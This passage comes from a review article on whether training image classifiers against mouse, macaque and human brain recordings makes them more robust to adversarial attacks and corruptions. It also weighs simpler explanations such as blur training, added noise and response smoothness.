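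They kept the rest of the 2019 set-up and retrained the mouse-based networks from the published data for comparison. On grey-scale CIFAR-10, the thresholded target performed similarly to the neural one under Gaussian noise and matched it under the boundary attack. It also improved robustness to the transferred one-step attack. Neither target protected against SimBA, a black-box attack that changes one pixel or frequency component at a time and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence.

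The pixel target also improved average accuracy over the 15 common corruptions. It worked with colour images and with pairs taken from CIFAR-10 itself. As few as 100 images gave a meaningful gain. As with the neural versions, adversarially trained networks still performed much better.

Attias and colleagues claim "the same robustness improvements observed with neural data" in their abstract, which is a stronger claim than their tests support. They ran no white-box attacks, such as projected gradient descent or the gradient-based boundary attack used in the 2019 paper. The boundary attack in their main comparison used only the network's answers and ran for 50 steps, against 10,000 in a separate analysis of the perturbations, so the perturbations it found may have been much larger than necessary. On common corruptions, they compared the pixel target with no regularizer, not with the neural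 target. They also chose T and α partly by checking that robustness improved, which gives the pixel target a slight advantage. They didn't try a pixel-based substitute for macaque co-training, where the shuffled control had failed completely.

Still, the result badly weakens the claim that mouse neurons supplied the useful information, because a target made from pixels and one threshold does about as well as the neural target wherever the two have been compared. The neural target had seemed to capture something particular to the brain because it beat shuffled similarities and VGG19 features in 2019. The recordings may have helped researchers find a good target, but on present evidence they weren't needed to build it.

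A correlation of 0.83 with pixel similarities leaves about 31% of the variance in the V1 similarities unexplained, and that remainder could still help in tests that nobody has run. The direct test would be to remove the pixel similarities from the neural matrix, train a network on what is left and attack it with white-box methods. If that network were no more robust than one trained on a shuffled remainder, there would be little reason to record from mice for this purpose.

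### Small recordings, small images

All these results come from small datasets, and the strongest attacks covered only some of the networks.

| Study | Source of the target | Images with targets | Classification task | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federer and colleagues | 392 macaque neurons | 270 | CIFAR-100 | None |
| Pirlot and colleagues | The same monkeys | 956, including gratings | CIFAR-100 | One-step |
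| Li and colleagues, 2019 | About 8,000 mouse units per session | 5,000 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, grey-scale | Projected gradient descent, boundary attack and others |
| Safarani and colleagues | 458 macaque neurons | About 24,000, extended to 100,000 by prediction | Tiny ImageNet, grey-scale | None until 2023 |
| Attias and colleagues | Pixels | Usually 5,000 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and simpler sets | Black-box only |

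V1 contains many millions of neurons, so a few hundred are a tiny sample, and each array or probe covers only a small part of the visual field. Several of the recordings also came from anaesthetised animals. Pirlot and colleagues expect larger gains from recordings of awake animals that know the objects they are looking at. They may be right, but more data may not help, because the benefit shrank when they moved from a weak network to ResNet50.

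Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, aligned a network with macaque V1 and found no significant improvement over ten training runs on any of 19 types of corruption applied to CIFAR-100. They trained CORnet-Z with Pirlot and colleagues' loss on 7,250 image–response pairs from 166 V1 neurons. They chose the strength of the regularizer by accuracy on clean images, so a stronger setting might have done better on corrupted ones. Their network was also much shallower than Safarani and colleagues' VGG19. They suspect that V1 is part of the problem, because its neurons respond to simple edges and react to slight changes in the image. Their main experiments add recordings from V4 and IT.

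## Do recordings from higher visual cortex and from humans work better?

Aligning a network with V1 gives it little direct help in telling a dog from a wolf. Aligning it with IT should help more, because the activity of IT neurons predicts very accurately how primates perform on recognition tasks. Researchers can collect human recordings without surgery, but the signals are much coarser than those from electrodes in the brain.

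### Aligning a network with IT

Joel Dapello, the first author of the VOneNet paper, also led the main study of IT, *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023). The team recorded from electrode arrays implanted in the IT of six macaques, using the recordings from three animals for training and keeping the other three for testing. They started with a CORnet-S already trained on ImageNet, then continued training all its layers on object recognition while also training its IT stage to resemble the recordings.

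They measured the match with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold the network's responses to a set of images, with one row per image and one column per unit, and let Y hold the neurons' responses to the same images. After subtracting each column's mean, the common linear form of CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

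where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose two neurons respond to three images with (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−3, −3), and two network units respond with (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1), all with the means already subtracted. CKA is then 90/(9.49 × 27.02), or about 0.35. It would be 1 if the network's responses were a rotated or rescaled copy of the neurons' responses, so no unit has to imitate a particular neuron. The training loss falls as CKA rises.

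The alignment carried over to the three test animals and to a second set of images with different statistics. According to MIT News, nobody had known whether researchers can currently collect enough neural data to guide a network in this way. The aligned network also made more human-like errors, tending to succeed on the images people got right and fail on the ones they got wrong. Across many different training settings, networks more similar to IT tended to match human behaviour more closely and to be more robust to projected gradient descent attacks.

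However, neither improvement extended to object categories missing from the IT training set, which Jain and colleagues describe as computer-generated images of single objects from ten categories, such as bears, elephants and faces. If alignment had made the network process images more robustly in general, it should have helped with other objects too. The network may have learned only something about those ten categories. Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets. These would help if the problem is too few categories, but researchers would have to record responses to every kind of object that the network needs to recognise.

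### V1, V4 and IT together

Jain and colleagues, whose V1 alignment had produced no significant gains, ran the most direct test of whether higher areas improve robustness to corruptions. They added recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, made while macaques viewed 3,200 images, and aligned each area with the corresponding stage of CORnet-Z. With the correlation loss that Pirlot and colleagues had used, aligning IT alone significantly improved accuracy on two of the 19 corruptions, pixelation and JPEG compression. Aligning V4 alone, or all three areas together, improved accuracy on none of them.

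Jain and colleagues then tried two other losses with all three areas. VICReg pulls the network's responses towards the recorded ones while keeping the responses varied and the features distinct. It improved accuracy on four corruptions: fog, frost, low contrast and changed colour saturation. InfoNCE, which trains the network to pick out the recording that belongs to each image, significantly improved accuracy only on low contrast, although they report two corruptions in the abstract. VICReg's gains on fog and frost differ from the earlier results with V1 co-training, which had helped with noise and blur but not with weather. It isn't clear whether V4 and IT or the new loss produced the difference, because the researchers did not test VICReg on one area at a time.

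A real neural target can beat a shuffled one just because the shuffled one lowers accuracy, so beating a shuffled control does not by itself show that the recordings help. In this study, shuffling the recordings with the correlation loss substantially lowered accuracy on all 19 corruptions, but the correctly matched recordings had not improved on a network with no neural target. With VICReg, the real recordings beat shuffled ones on nine corruptions, and with InfoNCE, shuffling made no difference.

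These small gains don't contradict the IT result on attacks, because the two studies differed in several ways. Jain and colleagues used a much shallower network that had not been pretrained on ImageNet and reached only about 45% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images. The studies also used different losses and showed the animals different images.

### Human fMRI, region by region

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. It can cover the whole brain in one session, so researchers can compare regions in the same person with the same images. *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares seven regions this way: V1, V2, V4 and four areas further forward in the visual system.

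The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which people viewed thousands of everyday photographs in a high-resolution scanner. The main experiments used one person's responses to 9,841 different photographs, most shown three times. As in the macaque co-training by Safarani and colleagues, a predictor trained on the recordings generated responses to new photographs, and the classifier learned to predict those responses. The new photographs here came from ImageNet. Each brain region had its own predictor and classifier, all ResNet18s.

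The classification task had 50 ImageNet categories, chosen to resemble the content of the scanned photographs. For comparison, Shao and colleagues trained a network without a neural target, one with targets from an untrained predictor, and two with V1 or TO responses generated from the wrong images. (TO, in temporal-occipital cortex, is one of the forward areas.)

Under projected gradient descent, all seven guided networks were more robust than the four comparison networks. V1 and V2 helped about equally, V4 helped more, and the four forward areas helped most, with TO ranking first. The ranking was consistent under AutoAttack and three other attacks, and recordings from three other people gave similar rankings. The robustness also carried over to image captioning when Shao and colleagues froze the networks and used their features to write captions. The attacks were tested more thoroughly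 here than in the IT and EEG studies.

Shao and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images, so their scores don't show the absolute gain. A network that falls from 80% to 40% scores 0.5, while one that falls from 60% to 36% scores 0.6 despite being right less often under attack. If a neural target lowers clean accuracy, the ratio can make the network look better than it is.

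Whether the ranking follows the ventral stream is also debatable. TO responds strongly to motion and overlaps with an area that researchers don't usually count as part of that stream. Its fMRI signal was less noisy than the other regions', and its predictor was more accurate. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that signal quality could explain why TO came first. fMRI also measures V1 activity differently from electrodes. Because blood flow changes slowly, the fMRI signal mixes V1's first response with later feedback from higher areas, so some of the V1-guided network's gain could come from that feedback.

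With CIFAR-100, the regions ranked in the same order, but the gains were smaller. Shao and colleagues suspect this is because the images are tiny. The choice of categories may also matter. They had picked the ImageNet categories to match what the person saw in the scanner, and IT alignment had also failed to help with unfamiliar categories.

### The shape of a category

In a 2025 revision of the paper, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, Shao and colleagues examined what the later regions contribute. Images of one category, such as dogs, evoke many different response patterns in a region. Together these patterns form a category manifold, often pictured as a cloud of points. Two categories are easy to tell apart when their clouds are compact and a flat boundary separates them.

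Along the human ventral stream, the clouds became smaller and easier to separate from one another in later regions. Guided networks inherited these properties, which predicted how much robustness the networks gained. Shao and colleagues then trained networks on the geometry of the clouds alone, and later regions again helped more, at least qualitatively.

A competing explanation is that neurally aligned networks are robust because they prefer coarse image detail, as Li and colleagues had proposed for networks trained with V1 recordings. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in a conference poster, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*. They found that neurally aligned networks do come to prefer coarse detail, but that this preference doesn't explain their robustness.

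The geometric account helps explain the benefit of later regions, but it also suggests that brain recordings may not be needed to get it. Category labels already specify which images belong together, so a loss that makes each category's cloud compact might give the same protection. None of the comparison targets in the 2024 experiments tested this, because the untrained predictor carried no learned category information and the shuffled targets broke the link between image and response. A fairer comparison would use a target with equally compact categories that is built without brain data, similar to Attias and colleagues' pixel target for mouse V1.

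### Co-training with human EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It is cheaper than fMRI and tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many places, blurred by the skull. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) used EEG from ten people who had viewed 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object, each photograph four times.

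Guo and colleagues averaged the four responses and kept 17 electrodes over the back of the head. They trained a ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify the photographs and simultaneously predict the EEG at each electrode at 100 time points, from 200 milliseconds before the photograph appeared to 800 milliseconds after. They built 24 versions, which differed in the branch that predicted the EEG and in which of ResNet50's four blocks fed it. They trained each version separately on each of ten people's EEG, with three random starts per person, for a total of 720 networks.

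The best version, which predicted EEG from the third and fourth blocks together, was more accurate under attack than a ResNet50 trained only to classify. Averaged over a range of attack limits, the gain was 8.0 percentage points under ℓ2 projected gradient descent, 4.4 points under the ℓ∞ version and 7.6 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation that changes the model's answer. The gains were limited but consistent. The weakest versions gained only one to two points, but all 24 improved on average under all three attacks.

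The attacks were weak, comparable to those in the original VOneNet tests, although Guo and colleagues call the gains surprising "given the high strengths of the attacks", citing an ℓ2 limit of 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image moves each value by about two-thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale. Seven of the ten ℓ∞ limits in the average were even smaller, at 0.001 (about a quarter of a step) or below.

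The versions that predicted EEG better also tended to gain more robustness. The link was strongest for EEG recorded about 90 to 140 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, which is also when EEG distinguishes images best. In that window, differences in prediction accuracy explained 53–61% of the variation in robustness between versions. The averages that Guo and colleagues list for the 24 versions give a correlation of about 0.78 under ℓ2 projected gradient descent.

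The 24 versions differ in architecture as well as in how well they predict EEG, so architecture may explain part of the correlation. In a version that reads from the third and fourth blocks, the EEG loss acts directly on both, which may regularize the network more strongly regardless of what the target contains. Guo and colleagues also chose the length of the time window partly because it gave the strongest correlation. Prediction accuracy varied only from 0.258 to 0.309, and the version with the highest value gained 5.3 points under ℓ2 projected gradient descent, while a version that predicted EEG slightly less well gained 8.0.

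In the controls, shuffled EEG and random numbers also made the best version more robust, though real EEG helped most. Some of the gain therefore comes from having an extra task, as Federer and colleagues found for ordinary accuracy with V1 recordings.

There is slight evidence that later visual processing matters. The networks best predicted signals from electrodes over early visual cortex, but their robustness was more closely related to how well they predicted signals from electrodes slightly further forward. Since every electrode mixes several sources, this is much weaker evidence about brain regions than the fMRI ranking.

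ReAlnet, a network built on CORnet-S, learned from the same EEG dataset, but Guo and colleagues point out that its robustness was tested with a weak one-step gradient attack. In *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, Kapitonova and Ball (2026) cite a 2026 version of the ReAlnet work among recent studies of neural guidance and credit it with closer alignment to brain and behaviour. They also cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which fMRI alignment improved generalization across visual categories. That result would bear directly on the main weakness of IT alignment, but a model that generalizes to new categories may not withstand attacks on them.

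### What each signal can teach

Human datasets used to have a clear advantage over macaque datasets in the number of images, but the gap has narrowed. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded IT responses from seven macaques to 8,233 different natural images over 109 sessions.

| Recording | What it measures | Timing | Example dataset | What it leaves out |
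|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the brain | Spikes from single neurons or small groups | Milliseconds | 8,233 images, seven macaques | Nearly all the other neurons in the area |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue, here 1.8 mm wide | Seconds | 9,841 images, one person | Differences between neurons within a cube, and the order of events |
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | Milliseconds | 16,540 images, ten people | Most of the detail about where activity arises |

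Repeating each image matters as much as the number of images, because averaging n presentations reduces random noise by a factor of √n. Averaging four presentations halves the noise in the EEG. Madan and colleagues' dataset contains more than 300,000 presentations, or about 36 per image across all the animals. Averaging those would reduce the noise to a sixth if the presentations were evenly spread across the images and their noise were independent.

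A neural target can teach a network to separate two images only if the images reliably evoke different responses. Each cube of tissue measured by fMRI contains well over 100,000 neurons. If one image excites half of them and another excites the other half equally, the signal is the same for both. Coarse signals may still convey which categories belong together, which is the useful part according to Shao and colleagues. Such signals are less likely to convey fine differences between neighbouring neurons.

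### Why the effect sizes don't line up

The next table gives the main results on robustness. For EEG, the ranges cover the 24 versions of the network.

| Study | Recording | Network and task | Test | Gain over a network with no neural target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dapello and colleagues | Macaque IT | CORnet-S, object recognition | Projected gradient descent | Robustness increased, but not for new categories |
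| Shao and colleagues | Human fMRI | ResNet18, 50 ImageNet categories | Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, several ℓ∞ limits | Kept a larger share of clean accuracy, most with TO |
| Guo and colleagues | Human EEG | ResNet50, 1,654 categories | Projected gradient descent, ℓ2 limits from 0.07 to 1.0 | 1.9 to 8.0 points |
| Guo and colleagues | Human EEG | The same | Projected gradient descent, ℓ∞ limits from 0.00008 to 0.1 | 1.1 to 4.4 points |
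| Guo and colleagues | Human EEG | The same | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 limits from 0.5 to 3.0 | 1.3 to 7.6 points |
| Jain and colleagues | Macaque V1, V4 and IT | CORnet-Z, CIFAR-100 | 19 corruptions, no attack | Significant on four with the best loss |

These rows can't be used to rank the recordings. The EEG gains are averages over chosen attack limits, and they would shrink if the averages included more limits so weak that neither network fails or so strong that both do. The fMRI scores are ratios to clean accuracy, so they can't be converted into percentage points without each network's clean accuracy. The networks, categories and amounts of pretraining also differ.

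Comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons across studies, and two of these studies compared brain areas. In the fMRI study, later regions worked clearly better, at least under attack. In the electrode study, IT worked only slightly better than V1 and V4, with significant gains on two corruptions, while V1 and V4 had none. Neither study shows whether human recordings work better than monkey recordings. Testing that would require training the same network on the same images with spikes, fMRI and EEG in turn, then running the same attacks on all three versions.

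## Is it the biology, or blur, noise and smoothness?

Mouse recordings, human EEG and fixed Gabor filters have little in common, yet networks that use any of them tend to improve on noisy images or under weak adversarial attacks. This may be because all these methods push a network to rely on coarse image detail, or to respond similarly when the image changes slightly. Engineers can get both effects without neuroscience, for instance by blurring the training images or adding noise inside the network.

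### Why fine detail is fragile

Spatial frequency measures how often brightness rises and falls across an image. In a photograph of a dark sofa against a pale wall, the change from wall to sofa is mostly low-frequency, while the weave of the fabric is high-frequency.

Suppose the wall is 50 steps brighter than the sofa on the 0–255 scale, and the weave's alternating light and dark threads differ by 2 steps. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 2 steps can erase the weave or swap its light and dark threads, but can only reduce the difference between wall and sofa to 46 steps. A network that recognises sofas by their fabric is therefore easier to fool than one that uses their outline.

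Random pixel noise does similar damage. On average it is equally strong at all frequencies, while natural photographs have most of their power at low ones, so noise swamps the fine detail first. Blur weakens the fine detail and the noise together. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the strength of a striped pattern with f cycles per pixel by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

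A Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 pixels leaves about 96% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 32 pixels, 50% in stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, and 6% in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. It also cuts the standard deviation of independent pixel noise by about 80%.

### Do robust networks rely on coarse detail?

In 2023 Li and colleagues measured which frequencies matter to their two networks trained with V1 recordings, one using mouse similarities and the other macaque co-training. They found the smallest perturbation that made a network assign an image to a chosen wrong category, then calculated the perturbation's half-power frequency, below which half of its power lies. An attacker has to change something the network uses, so a lower half-power frequency suggests the network uses coarser detail.

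Their second test used hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different category. They raised the cut-off between the two until the network chose the two categories equally often, and called that cut-off the reversal frequency. A lower reversal frequency means the network relies more on coarse detail. The two measures in the table use different scales.

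| Network | Half-power frequency of attacks | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary | 0.442 | 0.528 |
| ResNet18, mouse V1 similarities | 0.316 | 0.371 |
| VGG19, ordinary | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| VGG19, macaque V1 co-training | 0.306 | 0.376 |

The mouse target clearly shifted the network towards coarse detail. Mice have poor eyesight, and at the size the images appeared to them, a typical mouse V1 neuron prefers about 2.7 cycles per image, compared with about 16.3 for the macaques. Macaque co-training made the network more robust but barely changed the spatial frequencies of the attacks. Li and colleagues suspect that macaque V1 also encodes robust features that aren't low-frequency.

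They then looked at networks that other researchers had made robust without neural data, and added two simple ones of their own. One had a fixed blur layer (σ = 1.5 pixels) in front of a ResNet18. The other kept only the 512 patterns of pixel variation that account for most of the differences between training images. On CIFAR-10, all the robust networks relied more on low frequencies than the ordinary ones.

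Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the blur layer and plotted accuracy on corrupted images against reversal frequency. Most of the other networks lay close to the resulting curve, except those trained specifically for corruptions. This is good evidence that relying on coarse detail can produce much of the robustness by itself. Too much blur lowered accuracy again, and on ImageNet the other networks fitted the curve less well. Two adversarially trained ImageNet networks relied on lower frequencies than the ordinary network but were less accurate on corrupted images.

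The mouse-regularized network wasn't part of that comparison because it was trained on grey-scale images. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a blurred network with the same reversal frequency would be as robust as one with a mouse target. Li and colleagues attribute the robustness of brain-like models "partly" to low frequencies in their abstract and "mainly" in their discussion, and the macaque results fit "partly" better.

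### Fog and low contrast

A preference for coarse detail doesn't help much when the corruption is also coarse. Li and colleagues class noise as high-frequency, and snow, frost, fog, brightness and contrast changes as low-frequency. Blurring an image can't remove fog, and reduced contrast weakens both coarse and fine detail.

In tests on VGG16, Benz and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that adversarial training improves accuracy on noise but lowers it on fog and low contrast. The earlier study found the same for training with Gaussian noise. The frequency content of fog doesn't fully describe it. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin and co-workers in which training on fog's frequencies, without its spatial layout, did not prepare a network for fog.

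This pattern resembles the results for VOneNets, which improve on noise but get worse on fog, and for co-training on macaque neural data, which did not improve performance on weather corruptions. The low-frequency account does not explain as easily why Jain and colleagues' VICReg networks improved on fog, frost and low contrast after alignment with V1, V4 and IT.

### Training on blurred images

A fixed blur layer permanently removes fine detail, while training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images leaves the detail available but stops the network from depending on it. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight CNNs this way on grey-scale ImageNet photographs. In their strong version, each image was equally likely to stay sharp or to get a blur with σ of 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels. A weaker version imitated everyday defocus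 and left 69% of the images sharp.

Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 corruptions. Strong blur helped with every kind of pixel noise, even though the networks had never trained on noise. It did not help with contrast, saturation, spatter or weather, but it slightly improved accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks. *Better Models Through Worse Images*, a conference abstract, reports that blur training gave broader gains than training on noise or bad weather, because it helped with both blur and noise.

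Jang and Tong also trained an AlexNet on a mixture of sharp images and images that got blurrier towards the edges. This network was also more robust when tested without the blur. Both uniform and uneven blur can therefore improve robustness, which weakens the case that an eye-like layout is essential. However, this was an exploratory test on one network.

### Does it help to start with poor eyesight?

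Babies first see blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured images, and their vision sharpens over months and years. Several groups have copied this order when training networks. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, start with heavily blurred images and reduce the blur in steps. On CIFAR-10, their network trains for 13 epochs (passes through the training set) with a blur of σ = 2, 27 epochs with σ = 1, and then 160 epochs on mostly sharp images.

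To keep the network from forgetting, each stage also replays the earlier blur levels in proportion to how long their stages lasted. In the last stage, 27 out of every 200 images have the weaker blur and 13 have the stronger one, so 20% are still blurred. Over all of training, the share is 36%.

Raj and Gandhi compared this schedule with blurring a constant 20% of the training images. The average error on corrupted images was 17.6% with the schedule, 18.0% with constant blur and 24.6% with ordinary training. The 0.4-point difference between the schedule and constant blur is smaller than the difference between the paper's two results for the same schedule and network, 17.6% and 18.8%. Constant blur also did slightly better on clean images, with an error of 6.2% against 6.6%. Both methods therefore reduce the average error on corrupted images, but the infant-like order adds little, if anything.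 The schedule also made the network worse on brightness and contrast changes.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* (Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck, 2021), a network trained first on blurred images and then on gradually sharper ones was no better on the blurriest images than a network that had never seen them. A network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp images throughout beat people by about 10%. Mixed training also worked over the broadest range of spatial frequencies in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida, 2023).

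The best case for a developmental schedule comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They combined measurements of blur, colour vision and contrast sensitivity from birth to age 25 and spread them over the whole of training. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they split each image into its frequency components and removed those weaker than

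$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

P_max is the power of the image's strongest component, C_t is contrast sensitivity (from 0 to 1) at t months of age, and β and λ are constants. As the simulated child grows, the threshold falls and weaker components pass it.

Their balanced version was about twice as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50 on severe noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on poor-quality images. When they applied one kind of development at a time, contrast sensitivity helped with most corruptions and attacks, while blur helped only with JPEG compression and some kinds of blur.

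This seems to contradict Jang and Tong, but the length of exposure to blur may explain the difference. Eyesight sharpens faster than contrast sensitivity improves, so the blur fades early in the schedule, while Jang and Tong kept it throughout training. The contrast filter also overlaps with blur, because the weak components of a natural image are mostly the fine ones. Lu and colleagues argue that the filter does more than blur because it keeps strong components, which carry the overall shape.

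They also ran a good control for order, shuffling the degradations so that the network saw the same ones in random sequence. The chronological network relied more on shape than the shuffled one. But they report this control only for shape bias, not for corruptions or attacks, so the robustness could still come from the degradations themselves rather than their order. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that networks trained on unlabelled videos are more robust to corruptions when the training includes infant-like colour, blur and continuity over time.

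### Noise and smooth responses

VOneNets got most of their protection against attacks from spike-like noise. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether the correlations in the noise matter too. They used a small CNN trained on Fashion-MNIST and proceeded as follows:

1. Measure how an attack or corruption changes the activity of one layer.
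2. Compute the covariance of those changes, which shows which units tend to change together.
3. Add noise with the same covariance to that layer.
4. Freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the later ones on clean images.

They compared this correlated noise with uncorrelated noise and with uncorrelated noise that was equally strong in every unit. All three had the same average variance per unit. Under Auto-PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.16, accuracy was 33% with correlated noise, 8% with uncorrelated noise, 4% with uncorrelated noise of equal strength, and 0% without noise. On motion blur, it was 64% with correlated noise and about 30% in the other three conditions.

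For corruptions, though, the correlations were measured on the same kind of corruption used in the test and rarely helped with other kinds, so the method requires knowing the kind of corruption in advance. Protection against attacks transferred better, and correlations measured with Gaussian noise on the images worked about as well as those from attacks. Gradient attacks did more damage than Square Attack, which is reassuring, but Preble and colleagues don't describe averaging the gradients over noise draws. Adversarial training remained stronger, at 74% compared with 57% under projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.1.

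Correlations can also constrain a network without noise. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness*, took inspiration from the stable correlations between real neurons. Their layer adjusts its activations a over 16 steps to reduce

$$\lVert a-\phi(W_g a+b_g)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert x-W_h a-b_h\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when each unit's activity is close to the value predicted from the other units, where φ sets negative predictions to zero. The second term keeps enough information in the activations to reconstruct the layer's input x. The weights W and offsets b are learned during training and then stay fixed, so a perturbation can't easily produce an unusual combination of activations.

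Both the gains and the networks were small. Shah and Raj claim an average gain of 6 points on attacked MNIST digits, but the accuracies in their table average to a gain of about 1.5. At the smallest attack limit, their network was less accurate than the ordinary one (88.1% vs. 90.0%).

Smooth responses can also be a direct training goal. Benz and colleagues measure smoothness by comparing the gradient of the loss L at an image x with the gradient after a small change ν:

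$$\cos\!\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\;\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\big)$$

A value near 1 means the loss changes almost linearly around the image. The value stayed near 1 throughout adversarial training but was much lower in ordinary training. The paper cites earlier work that trained networks directly for this kind of linearity and matched adversarial training.

The next table compares the gains from these methods with their drop in performance on clean images. Raj and Gandhi's two rows show error instead of accuracy.

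| Method | Network and images | Gain | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur training, Jang and Tong | Eight CNNs, ImageNet | 13.6% to 19.6% under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.001 | "Minimal downsides", no figure in the main text |
| Decreasing blur, Raj and Gandhi | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Corruption error 25.0% to 18.8% | Error 5.2% to 6.9% |
| Decreasing blur, Raj and Gandhi | ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet categories | Corruption error 51.9% to 49.0% | Error 11.0% to 16.0% |
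| Developmental schedule, Lu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 11% to 39% under their strongest projected gradient descent attack | 4.3 points lower on a set of 565 categories |
| Correlated noise, Preble and colleagues | Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 0% to 33% under Auto-PGD at 0.16 | Falls as the noise gets stronger |
| Fixed covariance, Shah and Raj | Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 7.7% to 12.7% at 0.1 | 88.7% to 89.4% |

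A gentler version of Lu and colleagues' schedule raised clean accuracy by two points and still improved robustness, so making a model more robust doesn't have to lower its clean accuracy. Raj and Gandhi's ResNet-50, however, lost five points on clean images and gained less than three on corrupted ones.

### Is a simple explanation still a biological one?

Defenders of the biological approach can reply that blur and noise may be how the brain becomes robust. Much of what people see is blurred because it is out of focus or in peripheral vision. Jang and Tong's strong-blur networks also predicted V1 and V2 neurons better than ordinary networks did, even though the monkeys had seen only clear images. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) found that robust networks are tuned to spatial frequencies closer to those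 of V1.

This is a good reply to the question of how brains work, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to record from animals, because blurring a photograph takes almost no effort. A preference for coarse detail also can't fully explain biological robustness, since people can see fine detail and still aren't fooled by the perturbations that fool networks.

A stronger argument for the biology is that some of its details still help after researchers control for simpler causes. In networks without noise, V1-like Gabor filters scored two points higher on corrupted images than uniformly drawn ones. A poster by Shao, Ren and colleagues also reported that a preference for coarse detail doesn't explain the robustness of neurally aligned networks.

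### Which controls separate the explanations

Besides shuffled neural targets, the controls that address this dispute most directly match either frequency content or noise. The first kind compares a biological model with a blurred network that relies equally on coarse detail. The second adds noise to an ordinary network, in the same amount and at the same stage as in the biological model. The table lists the main controls, including some that test related explanations.

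| Control | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matched frequency content | Li and colleagues, blur layers against networks made robust without neural data | Blur matched most of them on CIFAR-10, fewer on ImageNet |
| Matched frequency content | R-Blur against uniform blur | R-Blur did better, but the uniform blur was too strong for a fair match |
| Matched noise | VOneNet's noise on learned filters | Less than half of the VOneNet's combined gain |
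| Matched noise | Preble and colleagues, same variance with and without correlations | Correlations helped with most changes to the image |
| Shuffled neural targets | Mouse V1 similarities | About half of the adversarial gain remained |
| Shuffled neural targets | Macaque V1 co-training | No gain on corruptions remained |
| Shuffled neural targets | Human EEG | Some of the adversarial gain remained |
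| Target without neurons | Pixel similarities in place of mouse V1 | Similar robustness where researchers compared the two |
| Same degradations, different order | Lu and colleagues, shuffled in time | Chronological order increased shape bias |
| Blur without a schedule | Raj and Gandhi, constant 20% | Nearly the same corruption error |

Comparison with shuffled targets can't rule out the low-frequency account, because a real target would beat a shuffled one even if the only useful information in the real target were the coarse layout of the images. The pixel target doesn't rule it out either, because pixel similarities also depend mostly on coarse patterns of light and dark.

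One could test the mouse target directly by training grey-scale networks with increasing blur until one matches the mouse-regularized network's reversal frequency of 0.371, then running the same attacks and corruptions on both. If the mouse-regularized network were still more robust, the advantage would have to come from something other than this preference for coarse detail.

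## Do models that predict neurons better prove more robust?

Most of the experiments so far change a network and measure how its robustness changes. Researchers can also compare many existing networks and check whether those that predict neurons better are harder to fool. Dapello and colleagues did this in 2020 and found a strong correlation, which led them to build VOneNets.

### Thirty networks and one set of recordings

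Dapello and colleagues compared 30 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to large ResNets and DenseNets, including three adversarially trained ResNet50s. For each network, they used regression to predict how 102 macaque V1 neurons responded to 450 images of naturalistic textures and noise. They then averaged the network's accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks in three norms, using the smaller of two perturbation sizes for each norm (1/1020 for ℓ∞, for example).

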